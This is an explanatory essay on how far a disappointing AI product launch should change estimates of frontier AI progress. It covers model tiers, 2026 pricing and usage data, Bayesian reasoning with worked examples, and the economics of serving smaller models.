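# What an underwhelming consumer AI launch says about frontier capability

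## What a product launch shows, and four meanings of "the frontier"

Most people know large AI models only through consumer products like OpenAI's ChatGPT, so they learn how far the technology has come from product launches. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, much of the public was disappointed. About a week later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. If Altman was right, the launch was good evidence of what OpenAI could serve to hundreds of millions of people, but weaker evidence of what it could build. How much weaker depends partly on what "the frontier" of AI means, and the term has at least four common meanings.

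### Models, tiers and measures

Developers pay for computation both to train a model and to run it. Training is a one-time cost, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, counted in FLOP. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and its cost grows with every user. Developers measure inference in tokens, which are fragments of text that average a little less than an English word. Most current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much computation they may use to do so. More effort tends to help on hard problems, but it makes the answer slower and more expensive.

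ChatGPT has a free tier, cheap paid plans called Go and Plus, and more expensive plans for heavy users and businesses. Programmers can instead pay by the token through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One important summary measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% reliability. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates this horizon. The podcast host Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that it doubled every seven months up to mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since. By July 2026 the best models had exceeded the range that METR's task set can measure, which ends somewhere between 12 and 24 hours of human work. The tasks are mostly well-specified software jobs, the kind of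 work AI does best.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of about 40 benchmarks. GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 158. Each recent score has an uncertainty range roughly ten points wide, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

### Four things people call the frontier

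The internal frontier is the most capable model or system a developer has working, released or not. The released frontier is the most capable system an outsider can buy, regardless of price or waiting time. The affordable frontier is the best model available at a given price and speed, which is what a firm choosing a model for its call centre mainly cares about. The default product is what a typical user of a free or cheap tier gets without changing any settings.

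In May 2026 OpenAI was at four different levels at once. Wiblin recounts that the company announced that month that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. No customer could use that model. According to OpenAI's help pages, the models customers could use depended on their plan. The default was GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI did not replace until August, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats*.

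| Meaning of "the frontier" | OpenAI in May 2026 | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal frontier | Unreleased model that disproved the unit distance conjecture | None published |
| Released frontier | GPT-5.5 Pro, on the Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | 159.4 |
| Affordable frontier, for a Plus subscriber | GPT-5.5 Thinking, chosen by hand from a menu | 158.2 |
| Default product | GPT-5.5 Instant, with limited use on free accounts | No separate score |

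On the index, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro is too small to be meaningful. The drop was much steeper for Plus and Go subscribers who sent more than 160 messages in three hours, because they fell back to a "mini" version until the limit reset. GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI had released in March, scores 148.7, more than ten points below GPT-5.5 Pro and about level with GPT-5 from the previous August. If the fallback was a model of that class, paying customers who hit the cap got roughly the capability of a model released nine months earlier.

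The default product is the hardest of the four to place, because Epoch AI's index gives each model a single score regardless of reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 is listed at 149.7 both with reasoning switched off and at high effort. GPT-5.5's score of 158 therefore probably overstates the capability free users got in Instant, and the index doesn't show by how much.

The same spread existed in the autumn, and it was tied to price. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra went first to Business customers and to Pro subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Free users had GPT-5.6 Luna, so a person who opened a free account in the first week of September to test GPT-6 would have tested a model from the previous generation. OpenAI now builds the split into its product names. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026,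 it offers Astra for a customer's "hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work.

### Underwhelming, compared with what

An underwhelming launch here means one that informed observers judge to fall short of what they had expected, so the judgement depends on their expectations as well as on the model. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained 8.2 points on the ECI in eight and a half months, or about a point a month. A new model that arrived six months after the last one and scored six points higher would be exactly on trend, but observers could call it a flop or a leap depending on whether they had expected twelve points or three. Wiblin describes GPT-5 as both "bang on" the existing trend and a massive flop in the public imagination.

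Release timing also affects how much progress a launch appears to show. OpenAI spread those 8.2 points over five launches. One of them, GPT-5.1 in November 2025, scored no higher than GPT-5 had in August, and GPT-5.2 gained four points four weeks later. Anyone judging the field's pace by the November launch would have concluded that progress had stopped. If OpenAI had released nothing until April, the same work would have looked like a jump.

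A launch can also fall short of expectations about either the model or the product. When GPT-6.2 came out, Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported impressive benchmark results, but also complaints from early testers that it got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too soon and gave confusing answers. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that the experience could still be better. The benchmarks may have overstated the model's capability, or a strong model may have been released in a clumsy product. Either launch could be called "underwhelming", but the two explanations have quite different implications for the frontier.

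### Cost as part of capability

A good objection to separating these meanings is that a model that costs more to run than the work is worth will not change the economy, however clever it is. Perhaps cost therefore belongs in the definition of capability, and the affordable frontier is the only one worth tracking. A model's results also depend on how much computation it is allowed to use, so a score that doesn't state that amount is incomplete. On this view, a better model in the lab counts for little if it is too expensive to use.

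Events in 2026 strongly supported the objection. That summer Anthropic released Fable 5, which *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, by the corporate-spending company Ramp, called the best-performing model on the market. It was also the most expensive, at roughly $10 per million tokens, twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One month after its release, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on them. Sol made up 25% of OpenAI's tokens. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a model breakdown from Ramp's index in which Fable 5 has only 8% of July spending, against 28% for the older Opus 4.8. But the ten Claude models in that breakdown add up to just 63%, and Fable 5's share of the listed total is about 13%, close to Ramp's 11.4%.

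Ramp's next letter, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, reported that frontier models' share of tokens had slipped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%. Some firms had made cheaper models the company-wide default. The effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41% since March, to 68 cents, and Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune (2026) that this was a "crack in the AI thesis". Developers also offered cheaper models. Mills (2026) reported in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that in a single week in September, OpenAI halved the cost of its Sol and Luna models for top business customers, and Anthropic released an Opus that it said cost about 40% less to run than the one before. Both moves were close to what this report calls cost-optimized launches, in which a developer chooses a model mainly for its price, speed or ease of serving.

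Data from services that pass requests on to many different models look even more dramatic. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) found that on OpenRouter, a marketplace with about 400 models, roughly 80% of volume went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to those priced at $5 or more. Selland was testing the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea of "overshooting", in which a market leader supplies more performance than mainstream customers can use. The top high-performance models' share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to findings from the news site The Information cited in 李's *AI模型遭遇消费降级*. At a similar service run by the hosting company Vercel, open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, handled 56% of tokens in August, according to *Open weight models process majority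 of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it counts tokens rather than spending. In June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens but less than 4% of spending, so a token from any other model cost about ten times as much on average. Customers were still spending nearly all their money on the more expensive models. Ramp's latest data show a similar pattern. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the flagships (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7%. The investor Tunguz points out that OpenRouter's rankings are also biased because they exclude traffic on the model developers' own services, where much of the flagship use happens.

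Token counts also don't show how people combine models. In *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch*, the developer Breunig (2026) describes talking a design through with Fable and then giving a written brief to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that costs about a ninth as much, to write the code. The cheaper model produces nearly all the tokens in such a project, even though the decisions that shaped it came from Fable. Factors other than price also held Fable back. Breunig says its access controls and data-retention rules worried companies, and MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep their users even on OpenRouter, where switching takes almost no effort.

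The reports show only that a cheaper model is good enough for a large and growing share of everyday work, not that nobody wants the best model. An investor in Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*).

Whether that settles the objection depends on what someone wants to forecast. To replace a million hours of office work, a model has to do about a million hours' worth of tasks, each for less than the person cost. Forecasts of jobs and revenue therefore depend on the affordable frontier, and the objection is correct for them. For forecasts of research and danger, a few runs can be enough. OpenAI's model needed to disprove the unit distance conjecture only once, so the run's retail cost hardly matters. An attacker who wants to break into one valuable network can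 likewise pay for a lot of inference. These forecasts depend on the internal frontier, and also on the released frontier when the concern is misuse by outsiders.

Fable 5 shows how the two kinds of forecast can diverge. Its 6% share of Anthropic's tokens was a fair guide to how much business work it was doing that month, but gave no indication of what it could do in a cyberattack. The US government had been worried enough about that risk to order Anthropic to suspend access for foreign customers, though it later lifted the order.

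Cost still matters when a developer uses its best model for research. Thousands of copies writing code and running experiments need chips that could otherwise train the next model. Once staff are abundant, chips become the tighter limit, which Wiblin gives as the main reason to doubt that automating a laboratory's staff would speed it up very much. A brilliant internal model that is extremely expensive to run might still produce a famous proof while doing little to speed up research.

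## How far a weak launch should move an estimate

A weak launch could mean that progress has slowed, or only that the developer chose to sell something cheap. It is still evidence about the frontier, but its strength depends largely on how often launches disappoint when progress is going well.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Hypothesis F is that the internal frontier is still advancing at about its recent pace or faster, and hypothesis S is that it has slowed. There are many speeds in between, but two hypotheses are enough to show how the reasoning works. U is an underwhelming launch, and P(U|S) is the probability of U if S is true.

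The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the probability of a claim with the probability of its opposite. Someone who gives S a 30% chance has odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, writes Bayes' rule in a form that needs only one multiplication. Applied to a launch, it reads:

odds of S after the launch = odds of S before it × P(U|S) / P(U|F)

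The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the weak launch is under S than under F. If the ratio is 1, the launch was equally likely either way and should not change the estimate. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds of S, not its probability, so it raises the probability from 30% to 46%, but from 90% to only 95%.

People often forget to estimate the denominator, which is the probability of an underwhelming launch without a stall. A commentator who writes that a launch is exactly what a stall would look like may well be right that P(U|S) is high. But if launches disappoint just as often when progress is fast, the ratio is 1 and the commentator has learned nothing about the frontier.

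### A worked example

Let K stand for a cost-optimized launch. An underwhelming launch is either cost-optimized or it isn't, so its total probability is the sum of two parts:

P(U|F) = P(K|F) × P(U|K,F) + P(not K|F) × P(U|not K,F)

P(U|S) = P(K|S) × P(U|K,S) + P(not K|S) × P(U|not K,S)

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another reader could reasonably choose others.

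We can start with a 30% chance that the frontier has slowed (S) rather than kept its pace (F), and assume that 70% of launches are cost-optimized under either hypothesis. A cheap model will often disappoint even when the developer has something much better in-house, so we assume a cost-optimized launch has a 60% chance of underwhelming under F and 90% under S. The probabilities differ much more when the developer releases its best model, which we assume would disappoint 10% of the time under F and 80% under S.

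P(U|F) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

P(U|S) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87

The likelihood ratio is 0.87 / 0.45, or about 1.9. It raises the odds of S from 0.43 to 0.83, or a probability of 45%. So the weak launch is real evidence of a slowdown, but on these numbers F is still more likely.

The same calculation is easier to check as counts. In 1,000 imaginary cases that match the assumptions, the frontier has slowed in 300 and is advancing fast in 700. "Impressive" here means any launch that isn't underwhelming.

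| Launch | Frontier has slowed | Frontier advancing fast | Probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwhelming, cost-optimized | 189 | 294 | 39% |
| Underwhelming, not cost-optimized | 72 | 21 | 77% |
| Impressive, cost-optimized | 21 | 196 | 10% |
| Impressive, not cost-optimized | 18 | 189 | 9% |
| All launches | 300 | 700 | 30% |

There are 576 underwhelming launches in the table, and the frontier has slowed in 261 of them, which is the 45% again.

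The final estimate depends heavily on the starting one. With a ratio of 1.9, someone who gave S a 10% chance before the launch should end at 18%, and someone who gave it 60% should end at 74%. Because people can agree about what the launch showed and still disagree about the frontier, it is more useful to argue about the ratio than the final estimate.

How far the estimate should move also depends on how common cost-optimized launches are. If 30% of launches were cost-optimized, the ratio would be 3.3 and S would rise to 59%, but if 90% were, S would rise only to 41%.

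Hype also makes a disappointing launch weaker evidence. Suppose expectations were so high that a developer making fast progress and releasing its best model had a 50% chance of disappointing people, instead of 10%. The ratio would drop to about 1.5, and S would reach only 40%. Something like this may have happened with GPT-5, which disappointed the public despite being on trend.

### Explaining away

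In the example, a weak launch raises S from 30% to 45%. If an observer then learns that the launch was cost-optimized, S falls to 39%. If the observer learns instead that the developer released the best it had, S rises to 77%. These two estimates differ because the observer has a different explanation for the same launch.

Pearl described this pattern with a story about a Mr. Holmes, whose neighbour phones him at work to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Driving home, he hears a radio report of an earthquake and remembers that another earthquake set off the alarm not long ago. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, yet news of the earthquake makes a burglary less likely because it "explains away" the alarm. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010) gives a version in which wet pavement makes recent rain more likely, but less so once someone notices that the sprinkler is on.

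Pearl draws such cases as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diagram for a launch, one arrow runs from the pace of the frontier to the quality of the launch, and another runs from the decision to optimize for cost to the quality of the launch. No arrow joins the two causes, so before the launch, knowing about one gives an observer no information about the other. Likewise, if Mr. Holmes had heard about the earthquake before the neighbour called, he would have had no reason to worry less about burglars. Evidence for one cause makes the other less likely only once their shared effect has appeared.

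Explaining away is usually partial. Learning that the model was optimized for cost lowers the probability of S from 45% to 39%, not all the way back to 30%, because even a cheap model is more likely to disappoint if the developer has less progress to draw on. The probability would return to 30% only if cheap models disappointed equally often under both hypotheses. Dismissing the launch altogether because the model was built to be cheap is therefore a mistake.

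The drop is also small because the observer should already have suspected that the launch was cost-optimized. Of the 576 underwhelming launches in the table, 483 are cost-optimized, so a weak launch by itself raises the probability of cost-optimization from 70% to 84%, and confirming it adds little. Learning that the launch was *not* cost-optimized is more surprising, so it moves the estimate much further.

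### Using everything that is known

Someone who prefers the 45% might ask why they should use the extra fact about cost, since both figures are correct given the information behind each. A. J. Ayer raised this puzzle about probability in general in 1957, and I. J. Good answered it ten years later in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Good proved that a person who can get new evidence for free, and who then acts on it sensibly, never does worse on average than by acting without it. If some possible result would change the person's decision, they do strictly better on average. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, treats this as the Bayesian answer to why it is better to know something than nothing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs Good's proof and traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey and to Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published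 hers in 1931.

*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) works through an example about the weather. In a sunny region, the chance of rain tomorrow is 20%. Carrying an umbrella has a value of 3 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is −0.2 and a walker should leave it at home. If the barometer has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and the expected value rises to 2.8. If it hasn't, the chance is 15% and the walker should still leave the umbrella at home. Checking the barometer therefore changes the walker's decision only on the rare days when it has fallen.

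We can use the same reasoning to calculate how much it is worth to learn whether a launch was cost-optimized. Suppose someone is offered an even-money bet of $100 that the frontier has slowed. After a weak launch, the probability of a slowdown is 45%, so the bet loses money on average and a sensible person declines it. Now suppose the person can first learn whether the launch was cost-optimized. In 93 of the 576 cases it was not, and the bet then wins 72 times and loses 21. Taking the bet only in those cases earns an average of about $9 per weak launch, so the information is worth up to about $9 to this bettor.

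Schurz notes that Good's result assumes the information takes almost no money or effort to get, and looking into a company's reasons for a launch can take a lot of work. The result also gives someone no reason to gather information if their decision wouldn't change either way. A call-centre manager who only wants to know whether the new model answers customers well enough doesn't need the fact about cost.

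### Why an impressive launch counts for more

In the example, an impressive launch happens 55% of the time under F and 13% of the time under S, so seeing one lowers the probability of a slowdown from 30% to 9%. A weak launch multiplies the odds of S by 1.9, while an impressive one divides them by 4.2.

The difference arises because a company can sell something worse than the best it can make, but not something better. If a free chatbot solves a hard problem, its developer has at least one system that can solve it, and perhaps much stronger ones. If the chatbot fails, the developer may still have another model that can solve the problem.

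This is why it matters much less whether a model was cost-optimized when the launch is impressive than when it is underwhelming. In the table, S ends at 10% after an impressive launch if the model was cost-optimized and at 9% if it was not. After an underwhelming launch, S ends at 39% if the model was cost-optimized and at 77% if it was not.

However, the lower bound applies to the level of capability, while F and S are claims about how fast it is improving. To infer speed from level, we have to assume that a developer whose progress has slowed will seldom have something impressive to sell. But it might release a strong model that it had kept back for a year. If such backlogs were common enough that 30% of launches impressed people under S, an impressive launch would lower the probability of S only to 19%, and a weak launch would raise it only to 40%.

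Palaeontologists face a similar imbalance. The central example in Sober (2009), *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, is the search for fossils of intermediate forms between two species. Finding one is strong evidence that the species share an ancestor, but failing to find one is often only very weak evidence that they don't, because most animals leave no fossil that anyone will dig up. Suppose an intermediate species that existed had a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that somebody found. Finding no fossil then has a probability of 99% if the species existed and 100% if it didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.01.

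A weak launch is evidence that the developer lacks a much better model, because a developer that had one would usually have good commercial reasons to sell it. It is stronger evidence than an empty dig is that a species was absent, since fossils are harder to find than strong products. The more often developers hold back their best models or sell only smaller ones, the smaller this difference becomes.

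In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to treating missing evidence purely as a matter of probability. On the probabilistic view, as Brewer describes it, missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when scientists strongly expected to find it. But researchers who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even though they seldom have such expectations. Brewer argues that they do so because the absence gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions that connect the main hypothesis to what they should find.

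This is good advice about weak launches, where the most important auxiliary hypothesis is usually about cost. We can follow it and keep using the probabilities. A ratio slightly above 1 is still evidence, and the $9 bet shows how someone can use the same arithmetic to see that a background assumption is worth checking.

### Discounting a weak launch in advance

In the example, an impressive launch cuts the chance of a slowdown by 21 points, while a weak one adds only 15. A reader might suspect that this is a trick for becoming steadily more optimistic about AI whatever happens.

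It isn't, because the smaller step happens more often. The chance of an underwhelming launch in the example is 57.6%, and the chance of an impressive one is 42.4%. Weighting each final estimate by its chance gives:

0.576 × 45.3% + 0.424 × 9.2% = 30%

The average is exactly the estimate the observer started with. This holds for any choice of numbers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the short proof. The probability of S is the probability of S together with U, plus the probability of S without U. Rewriting each part as a conditional probability gives:

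P(S) = P(S|U) × P(U) + P(S|not U) × P(not U)

LessWrong's reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives older names for the principle, such as the law of total expectation, and explains that it covers the size of the change as well as its direction. If a weak launch is probable and moves the estimate a little, an impressive one must be improbable and move it a lot in the other direction.

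Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published an attack on the trials in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, but it took a good life as proof too, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. It also treated both fear and calm in prison as proof. Each inference could sound plausible on its own, but together they meant that nothing the woman did could count in her favour.

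A defender of the AI companies can make the same mistake by treating impressive launches as evidence of fast progress and weak ones as evidence only that the company has kept something better back. No launch could then count against fast progress. Discounting a weak launch is reasonable only if you already thought one was fairly likely under fast progress. In the example, the ratio is only 1.9 because a developer making fast progress still had a 45% chance of a weak launch. Someone who had put that chance at 10% beforehand, while agreeing about S, should use a ratio of 8.7 and end up at 79%. They can't raise the 10% to 45% afterwards just because the launch went badly, though they can revise it if they learn something new about the launch, for instance that the developer had chosen a smaller model to save chips.

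Someone who expects most launches to be weak also has to update more when one is impressive. Take an optimist who thinks launches underwhelm 85% of the time under F and 95% of the time under S. A weak launch barely raises this person's estimate of S, from 30% to 32%, but a rare impressive launch has to lower it from 30% to 12.5%. If impressive launches keep arriving more often than the optimist predicted, the optimist was wrong about how developers launch products.

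The rule applies equally to sceptics. Some people treat every disappointing launch as proof that progress has hit a wall, and every impressive one as clever marketing or a benchmark the developer trained for. If an impressive launch would barely lower their estimate of S, a weak one shouldn't raise it much. Suppose an impressive launch would lower such a person's estimate only from 30% to 28%. If the chance of a weak launch is still 57.6%, that launch can raise the estimate to no more than about 31.5%.

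Writing the estimates down before a launch is an easy way to guard against all of this. Only two are needed, the chance of an underwhelming launch if progress is fast and the chance of one if progress has slowed.

### When cost-cutting is itself a sign of slowing

So far the example has assumed that a developer is equally likely to launch something cheap under F and under S. There is good reason to doubt this, because a company whose larger models have stopped getting much better may only be able to improve price and speed. The decision to optimize for cost would then be a result of the slowdown as well as an explanation for the weak launch. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from the pace of the frontier to the decision about cost.

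If 60% of launches are cost-optimized under F and 90% under S, and the other numbers stay the same, the probability that a launch is both cost-optimized and underwhelming is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 under F and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under S. The ratio is 2.25, so the probability of S rises to 49% instead of 39%.

With these numbers, an observer who knows only that the launch was weak should put S at 49%, and learning that the launched model was cost-optimized doesn't change that estimate. Surprisingly, learning instead that the developer released its best model lowers S slightly, to 46%. A weak launch of the best model is still a bad sign, but the decision to release that model is now a good sign, and the two nearly cancel.

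The dependence could also run the other way. Fast progress attracts users, and serving them uses up chips, so a developer with a rapidly improving frontier might be under more pressure to economize. If 80% of launches were cost-optimized under F and only 60% under S, a weak and cost-optimized launch would raise the probability of S to only 33%. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in the same autumn that it released GPT-6 Astra, so a developer can economize while its frontier advances, but one example doesn't show which tendency is stronger in general.

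How far the estimate should move depends partly on why the developer economized. In Pearl and Russell's sprinkler example, the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain. Somebody who notices the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, which makes rain less likely. Somebody who turned the sprinkler on by hand can't infer this, because the season didn't affect whether it was running. A chip shortage that hits every developer, whatever its progress, is like turning the sprinkler on by hand. It makes a cheap launch more likely without being a sign that the frontier has slowed, so the 39% from the original example is about right. A company's free choice to stop building larger models is more like finding the sprinkler already running, and it calls for the 49%, or a higher figure if the link is stronger than these numbers assume.

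### Several launches in a row

One weak launch with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is modest evidence, but a run of them can be strong evidence. If the launches are independent, their ratios multiply, so five launches at 1.5 each give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, which raises S from 30% to 76%. An observer who dismisses each launch separately can miss a real slowdown for years.

The multiplication is easier to follow in logarithms, because multiplying ratios means adding their logarithms. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. People seldom know these weights exactly, so Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, proposed describing the uncertainty about each weight with a bell curve, since bell curves are easy to add.

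Suppose an observer's best guess for each of the five ratios is 1.5, but each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25. If the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel, and the combined ratio should be roughly 4.6 to 12.5, which puts S between 66% and 84%. But the errors are probably related, since the same person is making the same kind of judgement five times, and adding more launches doesn't average out a mistake the observer repeats each time. If every ratio is too high by that factor, the true combined ratio is only 2.5 and S is 52%, and if every one is too low, the combined ratio is 23 and S is 91%.

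An even bigger problem is that the launches may not be independent of each other. Pearl notes that updating step by step, using each new estimate as the starting point for the next, works only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. A shared chip shortage breaks this condition. Suppose there is a 50% chance, under either hypothesis, that a shortage lasts through all five launches and makes them all disappointing. Without a shortage, each launch disappoints 20% of the time under F and 80% under S. A single weak launch still has a ratio of 1.5, because its total probability is 0.6 under F and 0.9 under S. But five in a row have a probability of about 0.50 under F and 0.66 under S, so the combined ratio is just 1.3 and the probability of S rises only to 36%.

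Five weak launches are then weaker evidence than one. If progress is fast, the shortage is by far the most likely explanation for several disappointments in a row, and a shortage makes it hard to tell F from S. A single weak launch after the shortage had clearly ended would have a ratio of 4, which is higher than the combined ratio for all five.

If an analyst lowers a forecast because of a disappointing launch, a reader who treats the launch and the forecast as two separate bad signs is counting the launch twice. Similarly, ten critical reviews of one model add much less than ten weak launches would, because the reviews draw mostly on the same evidence.

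The estimate should also account for impressive launches. On the original numbers, one weak and one impressive launch have a combined ratio of 0.46 if they are independent, which lowers the probability of S from 30% to 16%. Counting only the weak launch would raise it to 45%. Sober illustrates this kind of selection with a fishing net whose holes are too big to hold small fish. A catch of only large fish is then no evidence about whether the lake has small ones. A list of famous AI disappointments has the same problem, because it would contain only disappointments however fast AI was progressing.

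## Why the model that is served is often a smaller one: serving cost and distillation

The examples above are based on the assumption that developers optimize most launches for cost. They have a strong reason to do so, because the cost of serving a model adds up when many people use it.

### What it costs to produce a token

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, so N counts only those.

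A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion operations to produce each token. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second does that arithmetic in 0.2 milliseconds (the chip figures are round numbers for illustration). But the chip must also read all the parameters from its memory, and must read them again for every new token because each token depends on the one before. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 5,000 gigabytes a second, the reading takes 20 milliseconds, so the part of the chip that does arithmetic is idle 99% of the time.

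Real systems can be this wasteful. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports utilization of 40–60% for training, but as little as 1% for inference. Reading a user's prompt is much more efficient than writing the answer, because the model can process all the prompt's tokens in one pass.

Developers reduce the waste by serving many users in a batch, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. But the chip also has to read a separate working memory for each conversation. Suppose this is half a gigabyte. A user served alone gets about 50 tokens a second. With 100 users, the chip reads 150 gigabytes at each step, which takes 30 milliseconds, so each user gets about 33 tokens a second. The chip's total output rises from 50 tokens a second to about 3,300, so each token costs roughly one sixty-seventh as much but takes about 50% longer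 to generate.

A model a tenth of the size, with a tenth of the working memory, would read a tenth as much data and do a tenth as much arithmetic. Its developer could answer the same 100 users ten times as fast, or serve about ten times as many people with the same chips. Batching helps both large and small models, so the large model remains at a disadvantage.

### Training a small model for longer

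A small model would be a poor bargain if it were much worse than a large one, but a developer can make up for size with data. Researchers track the effect through a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Sardana and colleagues use a formula from DeepMind's influential "Chinchilla" paper of 2022:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D_train^β

D_train is the number of tokens in the training text, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other two terms shrink as the model grows and as it reads more. DeepMind used the formula to find the best model for a fixed training budget, and researchers took from it a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues turned the problem round. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it most cheaply over its whole life, including the D_serve tokens it will process for users:

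minimize 6 × N × D_train + 2 × N × D_serve

Training costs 6N operations per token instead of 2N because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

Training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N operations per token, and serving it takes about 2 × N. Whatever the model's size, serving therefore uses more compute in total than training once the model has served more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. If a model with that much training served a trillion tokens a day, serving would overtake training after 45 days.

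The crossover comes sooner when measured in chip time, because generating text uses chips much less efficiently than training does. At 50% utilization in training and 1% in generation, a generated token takes about 17 times as much chip time as a training token, and serving overtakes training within a day. If good batching raises utilization in generation to 10%, it takes nine days. Experiments and failed runs add to the chip time used in development and delay the crossover further, but a popular product will still reach it early in its life.

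The compute needed for serving affects which model a developer should train. With the Chinchilla paper's coefficients, a 100-billion-parameter model trained on about 11.8 trillion tokens reaches its loss with the least possible training compute. A model half that size can reach the same loss with 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes 21% more training compute. But it uses 100 billion fewer operations for each token served, so at a trillion tokens a day, the savings offset the extra training compute in 15 days. Over a year, the smaller model needs 44% less compute for training and serving combined.

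In the smaller examples in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, training a smaller model on more text also saves compute. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model instead. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and saves 28%.

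Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters to test whether small models stop learning after enough text. They found no plateau, even for the smallest model at 10,000 tokens per parameter. But the standard formula overestimated the benefit of very long training, so the half-sized model in the example would probably need more than 28.5 trillion tokens. Developers still trained small models on very large amounts of text. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, for example, had nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the rule of thumb.

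In these comparisons the small model is as good as the large one it replaces. The public misses out on a different model, one with 100 billion parameters trained on the full 28.5 trillion tokens. The avoidable part of its loss would have been about 12% lower, but it would have cost twice as much as the small model to train and to serve. A developer could easily afford the extra training cost, which it pays once, and still refuse the extra serving cost.

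### GPT-5's smaller training run

Until GPT-5, each new GPT used far more training compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, the big model that OpenAI had released to a cool reception in February 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern.

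Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In the autumn of 2024 they found that post-training on reasoning gave much better returns. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would once have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could now be matched for $20 million and the same $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

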